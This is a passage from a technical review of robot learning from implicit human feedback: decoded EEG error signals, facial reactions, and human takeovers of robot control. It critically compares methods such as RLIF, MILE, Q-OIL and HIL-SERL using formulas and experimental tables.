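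The decoders were less accurate than in the first study. They missed 37 per cent of errors in sessions without pre-training and 29 per cent in sessions with it, which gives balanced accuracies of about 75 and 80 per cent. A weaker response to common errors could explain the difference between the two kinds of session, but so could tiredness or chance.

### Which decoding mistakes do the most harm

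Kim and colleagues concluded that missed errors do more harm than false alarms when the robot learns from scratch. In those sessions, the number of wrong movements correlated strongly with the number of missed errors (0.93) but hardly at all with the number of false alarms (−0.17).

Part of this is arithmetic, because a robot that makes more wrong movements gives the decoder more errors to miss and fewer correct movements to misjudge. The share of errors that the decoder missed is a fairer measure, and it had a correlation of 0.71 with wrong movements, compared with 0.49 for the share of correct movements that the decoder wrongly flagged. Missed errors still look worse, but by much less. With pre-training the order reversed, at 0.21 for missed errors and 0.58 for false alarms. This makes sense, because a robot that has already learned most of the correct movements makes few errors for the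 decoder to miss, and its main risk is unlearning those movements.

The camera also misread the gesture about 6 per cent of the time, and accurate feedback then trained the robot incorrectly. Suppose a person gestures left, the camera records "right", and the robot moves left. The person is satisfied and produces no ErrP, so the robot learns to move left in response to the gesture for "right". If the decoder wrongly reports an error, the two mistakes cancel and the robot correctly learns not to move left for "right". In the pre-trained sessions, the correlation between misread gestures and wrong movements was 0.80.

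The robot attributes a person's reaction to the situation its sensors recorded, which may differ from the situation the person saw. Better EEG equipment wouldn't solve this form of the credit assignment problem.

### A decoder that moves between games

To label the recordings used to train an ErrP decoder, researchers have to know which actions were wrong. If they know this for a whole task, they could write a reward for it and would not need the EEG.

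Xu and colleagues tried to avoid the circularity by training a decoder on one game, where the right moves were known, and using it without retraining on another. The five people in their study watched three games. In Wobble, a cursor moves left or right along a line of 20 blocks toward a target. In Catch, a cart has to get underneath a falling egg. In Maze, the player has to reach a fixed target on a 10-by-10 grid and receives only one reward, for winning or losing. The first two games are suitable for training the decoder because their right moves are obvious.

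The simplest way to use the decoder is to have a person watch every move the learning agent makes. Xu and colleagues found that this speeds up learning but would become impractical in larger games, since an agent may need thousands of moves. They therefore collected all the reactions in advance. A search program generated example games, people watched them, and the decoder labelled each move as right or wrong. People saw a move every 1.5 seconds and spent less than 15 minutes on each game, so each person could supply at most about 600 labels per game.

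The next step turns these labels into a reward that also covers moves nobody watched. Xu's team assumed that the labels reflect a policy that usually picks good moves but sometimes doesn't:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a)\big)$$

This is the same exponential form that Jeon and colleagues use for human choices, with $Q(s,a)$ as the value of move $a$ in state $s$. A learning program adjusts $Q$ to make moves without an ErrP likely under this policy and moves with an ErrP unlikely. Because the policy allows for occasional bad moves, one misread brain response has only a limited effect on $Q$.

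To get a reward for the current move alone, the method subtracts the discounted value of the next state $s'$:

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

For example, if γ is 0.9, a move worth 0.9 that leads to a state worth 1 gets a reward of 0. A detour worth 0.5 that leads to a state worth 0.9 gets −0.31. The method also adjusts the values with a baseline for each state, which smooths out irregularities.

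The agent then trains on the game's own reward plus this auxiliary reward, whose weight decreases during training. This limits the damage from decoding mistakes. If the decoder wrongly marked the only way out of a corridor as an error, a large fixed weight could keep the agent away from it permanently. With a decreasing weight, the reward for reaching the target eventually dominates, as long as the agent still explores enough to get there.

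Xu and colleagues report that training needed 76 per cent fewer requests for feedback and was 2.25 times as fast, so a game that would otherwise take 9,000 attempts to learn would take 4,000. They also compared ErrPs with labels people gave deliberately by pressing keys.

The speed-up shows that the labels contained useful information about the games, but not that this information had to come from brain responses. In a maze where the only reward comes at the end, almost any sensible hint speeds up learning, including a simple bonus for moving closer to the target.

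Because the reactions were collected in advance, people never saw the learning agent and couldn't react to any new mistakes it made, but their expectations also couldn't shift as it improved. MacGlashan and colleagues found that people judge an action partly against what the agent usually does, and in these experiments that standard came from the prepared examples throughout.

### A simulated arm and replayed brain recordings

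The experiment in Kim's thesis, which used a reward of one minus the decoded error probability, also appears in Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*. A simulated arm had to pick up a red can and carry it to a goal without hitting a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or some bread. This is much harder than choosing among three or four movements, because the arm makes up to 1,000 small continuous movements in each attempt.

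The Korean team compared three rewards. The sparse reward gave points for success and took them away for collisions. The engineered reward also gave points for staying close to a near-optimal path. The third reward added the decoded EEG to the sparse one:

$$r = r_{\text{sparse}} + w\,(1 - p)$$

Here $p$ is the decoded error probability, and the weight $w$ was normally 0.1. Each agent trained for 150,000 steps. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

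| Stage of training | Sparse reward | Sparse reward plus EEG | Engineered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Middle third | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Last third | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.54 |

Kim and colleagues describe the results with EEG as comparable to those with the engineered reward. Individual runs varied a lot, with standard deviations of 0.39 and 0.45 in the last third, so the difference between 0.39 and 0.54 may not mean much. The difference between 0.39 and 0.00 is much larger and needs an explanation.

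The paper cites Ehrlich and Cheng's study as the source of the replayed EEG, which was recorded while people watched a humanoid robot turn its head. Nobody watched the simulated arm carry its can, so the arm's success depends on how the team matched those recordings to its movements.

The paper describes a buffer that supplied the decoder with "time-aligned epochs" (short segments of EEG), but doesn't specify which event in the simulation each segment was aligned with. The two main possibilities lead to very different conclusions.

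The recordings may have played in order, whatever the arm was doing. If so, $p$ is unrelated to the arm's movements, and the average EEG reward is the same for all of them. If $p$ averages 0.3, each step earns about 0.07 on average, whether the arm is approaching the can or the lemon. This reward contains no information about the task. It could still change the results, for example by making longer attempts more attractive or by altering how the agent explores, but the agent wouldn't be learning from anyone's judgement.

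Alternatively, a program may have chosen the recordings, using a response to an error whenever the arm did something wrong by some programmed standard and a response to a correct action otherwise. The information about which actions were wrong would then come from the program, and the EEG would only add realistic noise. The experiment would measure how well an agent learns from a good reward after a typical decoder has corrupted it. That would be a useful result, since it would suggest that decoders of this quality are good enough for a fairly difficult task. But comparing this agent with one that had only the sparse reward would be misleading, because the program would have given it extra information.

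Shuffling the recordings would be a simple control to help tell these apart. If the agent still learned, the benefit couldn't come from information about the arm in the recordings. If it stopped learning, the information must have come from how the recordings were matched.

The follow-up, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025), makes the first possibility more likely, at least for the later work. The prepared segments "are streamed sequentially" to the decoder, with no stated link to the arm's behaviour. The decoder produces a new probability at every step, and training lasts 250,000 steps. The people in Ehrlich and Cheng's study contributed only a few hundred recordings each, so training must have reused the same ones hundreds of times.

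The follow-up changed the EEG reward to $0.5 - p$, so an uncertain reading adds nothing. This reduces the constant bonus that a reward of $1 - p$ gives to every step, although some bonus remains if $p$ is usually below 0.5. The team tried five weights:

| Weight on EEG | Success rate | Mean collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 2.41 |
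| 0.4 | 0.26 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.86 |

The benefit is much smaller here than in the first paper. Without EEG, the arm now succeeded 22 per cent of the time, possibly because it trained for 100,000 more steps. The standard deviations are again at least about as large as the success rates. Kim and colleagues conclude that small and moderate weights reduced collisions, but of the weights up to 0.3, only 0.3 reduced them, and only slightly.

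The two papers also differ on the best weight. In the first, the highest of three weights, 0.7, gave the best results. In the second, a weight of 0.5 lowered success below the level without EEG. Random readings should do more damage at higher weights, which fits the second paper but not the first. The difference in formulas may explain some of this discrepancy, since the first paper's formula adds a bonus to almost every step.

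Neither experiment can show that the arm learned from brain responses to keep its distance from obstacles, or that the method would work live. Santaniello and colleagues' 2026 study of blood flow was also offline. The Bremen sessions were simpler, but they are much stronger evidence about what an agent can learn from a person who is actually watching it.

### Faces of people who weren't asked to teach

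EMPATHIC, by Cui and colleagues, is the closest equivalent to the Bremen sessions that used facial reactions. The researchers recorded 17 people watching a simulated taxi drive around a small grid. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for crashing into a parked car. Observers' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, so they had a reason to care. The researchers didn't ask them to teach, and deliberately made the taxi drive imperfectly to give them something to react to.

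In the method's first stage, a neural network learns to estimate from a person's face and head movements which of the three rewards the taxi has just received. This requires recordings from a task where the rewards are known. In the second stage, an agent that isn't given the rewards uses the network to estimate them.

The agent knows that the three events are worth 6, −1 and −5 but not which is which. That leaves six possible rankings. It starts by treating them as equally likely, and after each event $e$ and reaction $x$ it updates the probability of each ranking $m$:

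$$P(m \mid x, e) \propto P(m)\, P\big(r_m(e) \mid x\big)$$

Here $r_m(e)$ is the reward that ranking $m$ assigns to the event, and the network supplies the last term. This form of the update assumes that the three rewards were equally common in the network's training data.

Suppose the taxi hits a parked car and the network, after seeing the person's face, gives a probability of 0.40 to −5, 0.35 to −1 and 0.25 to 6. One such reaction is weak evidence. After ten independent reactions like it, the odds are about 110 to one that a crash is the worst event rather than the best, but only about four to one that it is the worst rather than the middle one. The agent can therefore learn to avoid crashes fairly quickly, but it takes much longer to learn that they are worse than roadblocks.

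Cui and colleagues also asked human judges to infer the ranking from the recorded reactions. The judges' mean rank correlation with the true order was 0.21, which corresponds to putting about 60 per cent of pairs in the right order, compared with an average of 50 per cent for guessing. If people find these faces so hard to read, software probably can't learn much from a single reaction either.

In live sessions, the agent updated its beliefs while a person watched it drive. In nine of ten sessions, it ended with a better policy than random driving. Random driving is a low standard, but nine of ten is unlikely to be luck, because an agent that chose one of the six rankings at random would value passengers most in only a third of sessions. This is the clearest evidence so far that an agent can improve a policy using facial reactions that people didn't intend as teaching.

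The agent had very little to learn, though. Choosing among six rankings takes only 2.6 bits of information, and the designers had already specified which events mattered and what rewards were possible. The agent didn't have to discover that parked cars were worth noticing or work out which of its turns had led to a crash.

Cui and colleagues then applied the same network to people watching a robot arm sort objects. The network scored the robot's trajectories from the viewers' reactions, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the trajectories' actual quality. This is encouraging because the network hadn't been trained on reactions to that robot. A whole trajectory may be easier to judge than a single event, since people have more time to react and the scores can average out some of the noise. But the network only scored finished trajectories, and the robot didn't learn from the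 scores.

### Faces used on purpose

Earlier experiments asked people to teach with their faces, which makes the signal clearer but gives up much of the advantage of reading reactions. In *Face Valuing* (2016), Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton trained an agent to choose the right grip for an object. People gave it some explicit feedback, and it learned to predict future reward from their facial expressions. If someone tends to frown before pressing a button for "bad", the agent can learn to change its grip as soon as they frown. When people changed their preferences, the agent adapted quickly and with little explicit feedback.

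In this approach, the agent learns what a frown means from each person's own button presses, so nobody has to decide the meaning in advance, and the agent can also use unusual expressions. However, the person has to press the button often enough for the agent to learn the connection.

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, combined human feedback with the task's own reward. The agent keeps two estimates for each action, the usual value $Q$ and a prediction $H$ of the person's feedback, and chooses the action with the highest

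$$\alpha_q\, Q(s,a) + \alpha_h\, H(s,a)$$

The weight $\alpha_h$ shrinks over time, like the auxiliary reward in the EEG games. Early on, the person's feedback guides the agent because the agent has rarely reached the goal and $Q$ is almost useless. Once $Q$ becomes reliable, the agent no longer depends on the person. Most of the tests used simulated feedback with realistic delays, gaps and mistakes. The team also demonstrated the method with a camera that read a person's facial expressions while the agent explored a maze. This demonstration shows that the parts work together, but not how often they would work with other people.

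Li and colleagues' *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports a much larger experiment, which recorded 561 people using button presses to train an agent to play a version of Super Mario. The researchers told some of them to use their facial expressions as well. A neural network then tried to predict each button press from the trainer's face. Its predictions were better for people told to use their faces and for people competing against other trainers.

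In a later simulation, an agent could learn from the predicted feedback alone. This suggests that facial expressions can replace some button presses, at least for people who are already judging every move. The benefit of instructions also implies that posed expressions will produce better results than ordinary ones, so a designer training a household robot on spontaneous reactions can't assume it will reach the same accuracy.

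### How far these results extend

Apart from Li's study, these experiments had between 5 and 17 participants each, and results varied widely from person to person. In the Bremen experiment with the real arm, decoders caught every error for five people and about half of the errors for the other two. Seven people are too few to estimate how common each result is. The team had excluded two other people, one because of a loose cable and one who moved so much that the EEG cap slipped.

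The tasks that agents learned from live reactions were also small. Assigning one of four movements to each of four gestures means choosing among 256 possibilities, or 8 bits. A signal with 75 per cent accuracy carries at most 0.19 bits per reaction, so a perfectly efficient learner would need at least 42 reactions. Sessions usually had 90, so the robot could reasonably learn most of the task in one session, but a task with thousands of distinct situations would need far more reactions.

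The time people would have to spend watching is a serious obstacle for tasks like the simulated arm. Even if a person could give a separate reaction every second, 150,000 steps would take about 42 hours. With the real arm in Bremen, each gesture and movement together took 12 seconds, and at that rate the same number of steps would take 500 hours. An agent in a large task would therefore have to learn a model of people's reactions from a small sample and apply it to situations that nobody had watched. The EEG games and EMPATHIC both do this, but only in small grids where most situations resemble each other.

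The observers were also unusually attentive. In the Bremen sessions, people had one simple thing to watch and reported that they rarely missed what the robot did. If someone at home noticed only half of a robot's errors, the difference in average reward between correct and wrong movements would halve, from 0.8 to 0.4 with the real arm's decoder. The robot would need about four times as many repetitions to distinguish them as reliably, and more if most of its errors happened while the person was busy.

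## Experiments that trained robots on human interventions

A robot can detect without a decoder that a person has taken over its controls. In many of these experiments, the person uses a SpaceMouse, a knob that steers a robot arm in three dimensions, and touching it counts as an intervention. The hard part is working out which of the robot's actions was wrong, how bad it was, and whether the person's correction is worth copying.

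### One takeover, six readings

Suppose the paint can robot picks up a can at step 1, lifts it at step 2 and moves right toward the wire bin at step 3. At step 4 it is about to move right again, but the person takes over and steers the arm left. At step 5 they steer further left and release the can over the paint bin.

HG-DAgger (human-gated dataset aggregation) copies the correction. It adds steps 4 and 5 to the robot's training examples and makes the person's actions $a^h$ more likely under the policy π by minimising

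$$-\log \pi(a^h_4 \mid s_4) - \log \pi(a^h_5 \mid s_5)$$

People who demonstrate the task rarely start toward the wrong bin, so a robot trained only on demonstrations has few examples of how to recover from that mistake. Takeovers provide those examples. But Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, point out that HG-DAgger doesn't discourage the actions that people interrupt.

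*RLIF* learns from the timing of the takeover instead. It penalizes the robot's last action before the person steps in:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the person takes over at step } t+1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The move at step 3 therefore gets a reward of −1. With a discount of 0.9, lifting the can has a value of −0.9 if the robot always moves right afterwards. Once the robot has tried moving left after the lift without anyone taking over, the value of lifting returns to 0, and only the move to the right keeps its penalty.

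The argument for this approach is that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. For example, a driver who brakes hard just before a collision hasn't shown the car the best action, which was to avoid the situation. Bıyık objects in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that a uniform penalty ignores how the person corrected the robot and what they were trying to achieve.

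Spencer and colleagues' Expert Intervention Learning treats the takeover as a constraint on the agent's estimates of value. If $C(s,a)$ is the expected cost of an action and $B$ is a limit, the idea is to require

$$C(s_1,a_1) \le B, \qquad C(s_2,a_2) \le B, \qquad C(s_3,a_3) > B$$

Actions the person allowed must stay within the limit, and actions shortly before a takeover must exceed it. The robot also learns to imitate the person's corrections. The designer has to choose how many steps before a takeover count as bad, and Peng and colleagues report that this setting needs careful tuning.

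A takeover can also stand in for several comparisons. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, predict the states $\tilde s_1, \tilde s_2, \dots$ that the arm would have passed through if it had kept moving right. They assume that the person would prefer left ($a^h$) to right ($a^r$) in the first $L$ of these states, and minimise

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(a^h \mid \tilde s_i) - \beta \log \pi(a^r \mid \tilde s_i)\big) - \sum_{t=4}^{5} \log \pi(a^h_t \mid s_t)$$

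Here σ turns any number into a probability, and β scales the difference between the two actions. The first sum makes "left" more likely than "right" in the predicted states, so the robot can learn about places it never reached. The second trains it to copy the correction, as HG-DAgger does. The assumption becomes less plausible further ahead, because after several more moves to the right, the arm might be behind the bin, where moving left would hit it.

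Korkmaz and Bıyık's method, MILE, also learns from steps 1 to 3, when the person did nothing. In their model, the chance of a takeover depends on the values of the actions involved. The robot doesn't know these values, so the method assumes that people choose better actions exponentially more often, as in reward-rational choice. It can then replace a difference in value with a difference in log-probability:

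$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,a') = \log \pi(a \mid s) - \log \pi(a' \mid s)$$

This gives a predicted probability $p_t$ that the person steps in at step $t$. Leaving out the averaging over steps, the agent minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[-\sum_{t=1}^{3} \log(1-p_t) - \sum_{t=4}^{5} \log p_t\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[-\sum_{t=4}^{5} \log \pi(a^h_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

MILE is trained to fit both when the person stepped in and what they did, and a second network learns what the person expects the robot to do. RLIF penalizes the robot's last move before an intervention, while MILE takes the fact that the person had not yet stepped in as a sign that they expected something acceptable.

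*Q-OIL* uses corrections to guide exploration. It adds a small bonus $b$ to the steps the person controlled, so that the robot tries similar actions more often, and it keeps two estimates of value:

$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

$$Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + b\,\mathbf{1}[\text{person in control}] + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

Here $r$ is the task's own reward and $a'$ is the policy's next action. The policy maximises $Q_{\text{opt}} + \lambda \log \pi(a^h \mid s)$, with the first term averaged over all recorded states and the second over corrections. λ is about 0.1, so the policy imitates the corrections only weakly.

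The two estimates prevent the bonus from rewarding the mistake that led to the takeover. With a single estimate, a bonus of 0.1 and a discount of 0.9, the bonuses at steps 4 and 5 would add 0.17 to the value of the wrong move at step 3. In *Q-OIL*'s simulations, success fell as the bonus grew when the robot had one estimate, but stayed stable over a fiftyfold range of bonuses when it had two. The bonus also fades without adjustment as the robot improves, because people take over less.

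### Pushing the arm

People can also correct a robot by pushing it. Under Bajcsy's rule for physical corrections, a push that moves the arm away from clutter can also teach the robot to favor longer paths. Bajcsy and colleagues later proposed learning from such corrections one feature at a time. The robot would then raise the weight on distance from clutter and leave the weight on path length unchanged. A person who wanted to change two features would have to push more than once, and if the robot picked the wrong feature, it would update only the wrong weight.

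### When takeovers are the only reward

*RLIF* tested its method with an expert operator and a real, camera-guided robot arm. The arm had to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. After six rounds of practice, which took 20 minutes including resets, it succeeded in all 20 test trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth in seven rounds and succeeded in 19 of 20 trials. The arm started with five imperfect demonstrations, but its only reward came from the operator's takeovers. This is good evidence that a skilled operator's takeovers can train a useful skill without anyone defining success.

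The simulations tested what happens when the person corrects badly. The next table gives scores for three tasks, where 100 is roughly the level of a good reference policy. For the pen task, the score is the percentage of successful attempts.

| Task | Score of the simulated expert | RLIF | RLIF with randomly timed takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen | about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
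| Rotating a pen | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking | about 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walking | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping | about 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| Hopping | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

In the fourth row, a simulated expert that could barely walk trained a robot that walked well, but the expert used a separate and much better policy to decide when to step in. Every robot also started with 10 or 50 recordings of an expert performing the task.

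Timing the interventions randomly did little harm when the expert walked well, probably because only the robot's own actions can receive −1, so the method favours the expert's actions whenever the expert steps in. With a weak expert, this bias is harmful unless the timing is informative.

### What the guarantee assumes

*RLIF* also proves a limit on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one. The proof assumes that the person takes over with probability β, which must be above 0.5, whenever

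$$Q^{\text{ref}}(s,a^h) > Q^{\text{ref}}(s,a^r) + \delta$$

and with probability 1 − β otherwise. $Q^{\text{ref}}$ holds the values by which the person judges the robot, and δ is the shortfall they tolerate. If the robot then finds the policy that best avoids takeovers, its value $V^{\tilde\pi}$ satisfies

$$V^* - V^{\tilde\pi} \le \min\{V^* - V^{\text{ref}},\; V^* - V^{\text{exp}}\} + \frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

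where $V^*$ is the value of the best possible policy, $V^{\text{ref}}$ that of the policy the person judges by, and $V^{\text{exp}}$ that of the policy they act by. The number ε measures how often the trained policy differs from those two. The robot can therefore do about as well as the better of the person's judgement and the person's skill. The last term allows for errors that the person tolerates. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, values can reach 100, and with δ at 0.1 and ε at 0.5 the allowance is 5.

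The exact probabilities matter less than the assumption that takeovers depend on how good the robot's action is. Someone who steps in after 30 per cent of bad actions and 5 per cent of good ones doesn't fit the model, but the robot still does best by avoiding bad actions. The method fails if takeovers depend on something else. Suppose the person gets nervous near the hole and takes over during 40 per cent of correct approaches, but only 10 per cent of the time when the arm hovers at a safe distance. The robot then gets more reward for hovering than for inserting the peg, and the theorem doesn't apply because its assumption is false.

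Poor judgement about when to step in has a similar effect. *RLIF* kept the expert that scored about 20 at walking and replaced the values used to decide when it stepped in. The robot scored 103 when those values were trained on data from a very good walker, 67 when the walker was mediocre and 34 when it was poor. Someone who misjudges the robot therefore probably can't train a good one with this method, although someone who corrects it clumsily can.

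### Takeovers alongside a task reward

The system with the highest success rates, HIL-SERL, doesn't treat human takeovers as a reward. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, used it to train robot arms with a reward of 1 for completing the task. A classifier decided from camera images whether the robot had succeeded, and was trained on examples of success and failure that people collected in about five minutes. An operator supervised the robot's training and took over when it got stuck or was heading for trouble. HIL-SERL stored these corrections with 20 to 30 demonstrations and drew half of each training batch from that store.

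The comparison robots used HG-DAgger with the same number of attempts and a similar number of takeovers. Each success rate comes from 100 trials.

| Task | Training time | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Picking up and plugging in a USB connector | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
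| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
| Pressing a cable into a clip | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% |

The robots trained with HIL-SERL were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6. By the end of training, the operator no longer had to step in.

These results show that corrections are very useful to a robot that can also detect when it has succeeded. They don't show that takeovers contain more information than HG-DAgger extracts, because the HG-DAgger robots had no task reward. Removing the corrections is a better test of their value. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, the same learning system succeeded in 48 per cent of trials with the memory card and in none with the dashboard panel. It still succeeded in 100 per cent of trials at flipping an object in a pan, a quick movement that is hard to correct midway.

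Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly taking over for long stretches that end in success, because the robot then overestimates the value of its situation. In the paint can example, the person finishes the job, so the robot records a success two steps after heading for the wrong bin. Short corrections that return control to the robot make this overestimate less likely.

### Seven minutes with a mobile robot

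Peng and colleagues trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot without a task reward or any demonstrations beforehand. Their method, PVP4Real, sets target values for both actions at each takeover:

$$Q(s,a^h) \rightarrow 1, \qquad Q(s,a^r) \rightarrow -1$$

It then spreads these values to earlier steps, using a reward of zero everywhere, and also imitates the person's actions. Each robot trained for 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes of supervision, and the whole process took less than 15 minutes. The comparison robots learned only from demonstrations, with about the same amount of data. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

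| Test | Demonstrations only | PVP4Real |
|---|---|---|
| Driving down an empty corridor | 25% | 100% |
| Avoiding fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Avoiding a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Stopping for a person who suddenly appears | 60% | 100% |
| Following a person around a sharp turn (four-legged robot) | 0% | 100% |

The person being followed never made a sharp turn during training. Robots trained on demonstrations had rarely lost sight of the person, so they hadn't learned what to do when it happened. Robots trained on interventions had made such mistakes, and someone had corrected them.

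The real-world tests didn't include another method that learns from takeovers, so they can't show how much the value of −1 contributed. The rule for spreading values also has the weakness that *Q-OIL* tries to avoid. Once the paint can robot has learned to move left at step 4, the value of 1 for that move spreads backward and gives the mistake at step 3 a value of 0.9.

### Tests of the predicted comparisons and of MILE

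Cai and colleagues tested their predicted comparisons in a driving simulator with human supervisors. The car had to reach its destination without hitting anything, and the screen showed the supervisor where it would go over the next second. After 10,000 training steps, 2,900 of them under human control, the car succeeded in 76 per cent of test drives. An earlier method by some of the same researchers reached 46 per cent with 4,900 human steps, and Expert Intervention Learning reached 1 per cent with 6,900. A car trained to imitate 20,000 steps of human driving never succeeded.

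Tests with a simulated supervisor isolated the effect of the comparisons. The car succeeded in 81 per cent of drives with the comparisons and 42 per cent when it only copied the corrections. Predicting further ahead helped at first, and four steps, or less than half a second, worked best. Success eventually declined with longer predictions, as one would expect if the correction no longer fits the situation.

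Korkmaz and Bıyık tested MILE on a robot arm that had to put an eight-sided block through a matching hole. Its initial policy, trained on 120 demonstrations, couldn't complete the task. After four rounds of three supervised attempts each, the arm succeeded 80 per cent of the time, while methods that mainly copied corrections improved little. In a separate study with ten people, MILE's model predicted takeovers better than an ordinary neural network or a rule that always predicted no takeover. The model uses only the current situation, but Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people may wait for the robot to fail in a recoverable way before stepping in.

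### When people actually step in

For *Q-OIL*, eight people who knew how to operate robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks with HIL-SERL. This produced 24 training runs, with about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 recorded steps. People controlled the arm for about 40,000 of those steps. The researchers trained a reference policy for each task and used its value estimates to judge what happened.

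Compared with the best available action, the robot's choices were about equally good whether or not someone took over, which suggests that people weren't responding to single bad actions. Over the several steps before a takeover, however, the value of the robot's situation had usually stopped rising or had fallen. This pattern held for all eight people.

The corrections were also worse than most methods assume. The researchers counted how many steps remained to the goal after an action and divided by the number after the reference policy's action:

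$$\frac{n(s,a)}{n(s,a^*)}$$

Demonstrations averaged a score of 1.91 and corrections 3.16, where a score of 1 matches the reference policy. In 83 per cent of takeovers, the person made slower progress than the reference policy would have, and in 30 per cent they moved further from the goal.

Depending on the person, the correction was better than the robot's own action in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of cases. The figure would be about 50 per cent if corrections were no better on average than the robot's actions. At these rates, 30 to 48 per cent of the comparisons in Cai and colleagues' method would be wrong even in the state where the person took over, before the method extended them to predicted states. HG-DAgger would copy many actions that were worse than the ones the robot was about to take.

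### What this means for simulated people

Training with real people is slow, so much of the evidence for these methods comes from simulated supervisors. Most of these supervisors react to the robot's current action. RLIF's took over 95 per cent of the time when the robot's action was worse than its own by a large enough margin. Peng and colleagues' stepped in when an expert policy had less than a 5 per cent chance of choosing the robot's action. Korkmaz and Bıyık simulated a supervisor using the same model of takeovers that MILE uses to interpret them. MILE's advantage in those simulations shows that it works when its assumptions hold, so its tests with real people are much more informative.

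*Q-OIL* proposes a simulated supervisor that responds to progress instead. It is more likely to take over when

$$V(s_t) - V(s_{t-k}) < \delta$$

where $V$ is the reference policy's estimate of a situation's value and $k$ is the number of steps to look back. The researchers chose $k = 9$ and δ = −0.158 to fit the human data, then tested the model on recordings they had held back.

| What triggers a predicted takeover | Predicted takeovers that were real | Real takeovers that the model predicted |
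|---|---|---|
| Poor progress over recent steps | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| A poor current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Chance, at people's average rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Progress is the better predictor, but five out of six takeovers it predicted didn't happen. Because the threshold is negative, the model predicts a takeover when the robot loses progress, not when it only pauses. If each extra step to the goal multiplies the value by 0.99, a fall of 0.158 could mean that the robot went from 22 steps away to 44.

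The choice of simulated supervisor can change which method looks best. In *Q-OIL*, four people supervised six methods on two tasks, in 48 training runs, and the methods were ranked by final success. The simulated supervisor based on progress reproduced this ranking exactly. The one based on the current action ranked HG-DAgger too high, and the one that took over at random times made HIL-SERL look better than the action-based one did. A researcher who relied on either of these two could have chosen the wrong method for real users.

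With the four human supervisors, HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed. Their earlier successes came from other tasks and, for HIL-SERL, usually from hours of training, so these failures don't contradict them. The failures do suggest that both methods need either more practice or a more skilled operator than those four runs per task provided.

Waiting for progress to stall before intervening also weakens RLIF's guarantee, which assumes that the current action determines the chance of a takeover. If a person waits nine steps after a mistake, RLIF penalises the robot's action just before the takeover. Reinforcement learning can still attribute the penalty to the mistake, since a discount of 0.99 leaves 92 per cent of it after eight steps. But a robot that makes the same mistake and recovers within eight steps receives no penalty, so it isn't trained to avoid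 the mistake.

### How far the human data can be trusted

The finding about progress may partly reflect how participants understood their task. *Q-OIL* says they stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the researchers also instructed them to do this, the recordings would show a link between interventions and progress even if people without that instruction would react to single mistakes.

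The corrections' low quality scores depend on reference values from one trained policy per task, and that policy may undervalue good alternatives. If it learned to grasp an object from the left, it may have little experience of approaching from the right and could score a sensible correction in that direction too low. *Q-OIL* suggests that people and the final policies often used different strategies with similar success. This could explain some of the corrections that scored below the robot's own actions. Using several reference policies with different strategies, or letting each action play out many times, would give a fairer estimate.

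The controls may also have made people look worse. Participants watched two camera views on a screen and could move the gripper but not rotate it. Someone moving a real arm by hand might correct it more precisely.

An exact match in the ranking is only limited evidence that the simulated supervisor is accurate. A random ordering of six methods would match only once in 720 times, but three of the six were closely related: *Q-OIL*, *Q-OIL* without imitation, and the same learning system without the bonus. HIL-SERL and RLIF both learned so little that their order may be due to chance. The ranking also doesn't show how far apart the methods were, so a simulated supervisor could match it and still give misleading success rates.

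Given these limits, the finding about timing is better supported than the figures for quality. It held for every participant, and the progress model predicted takeovers better in recordings that the researchers hadn't used to fit it. But progress explains only a modest share of the variation in when people step in, and the eight experienced operators may not resemble people at home.

### Improving large robot policies

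Most of these experiments trained a small policy for one task. Companies and laboratories now often start with a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements, and then improve it with feedback. *Q-OIL* cites π*0.6 (2025), a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence that learns from experience, as an example.

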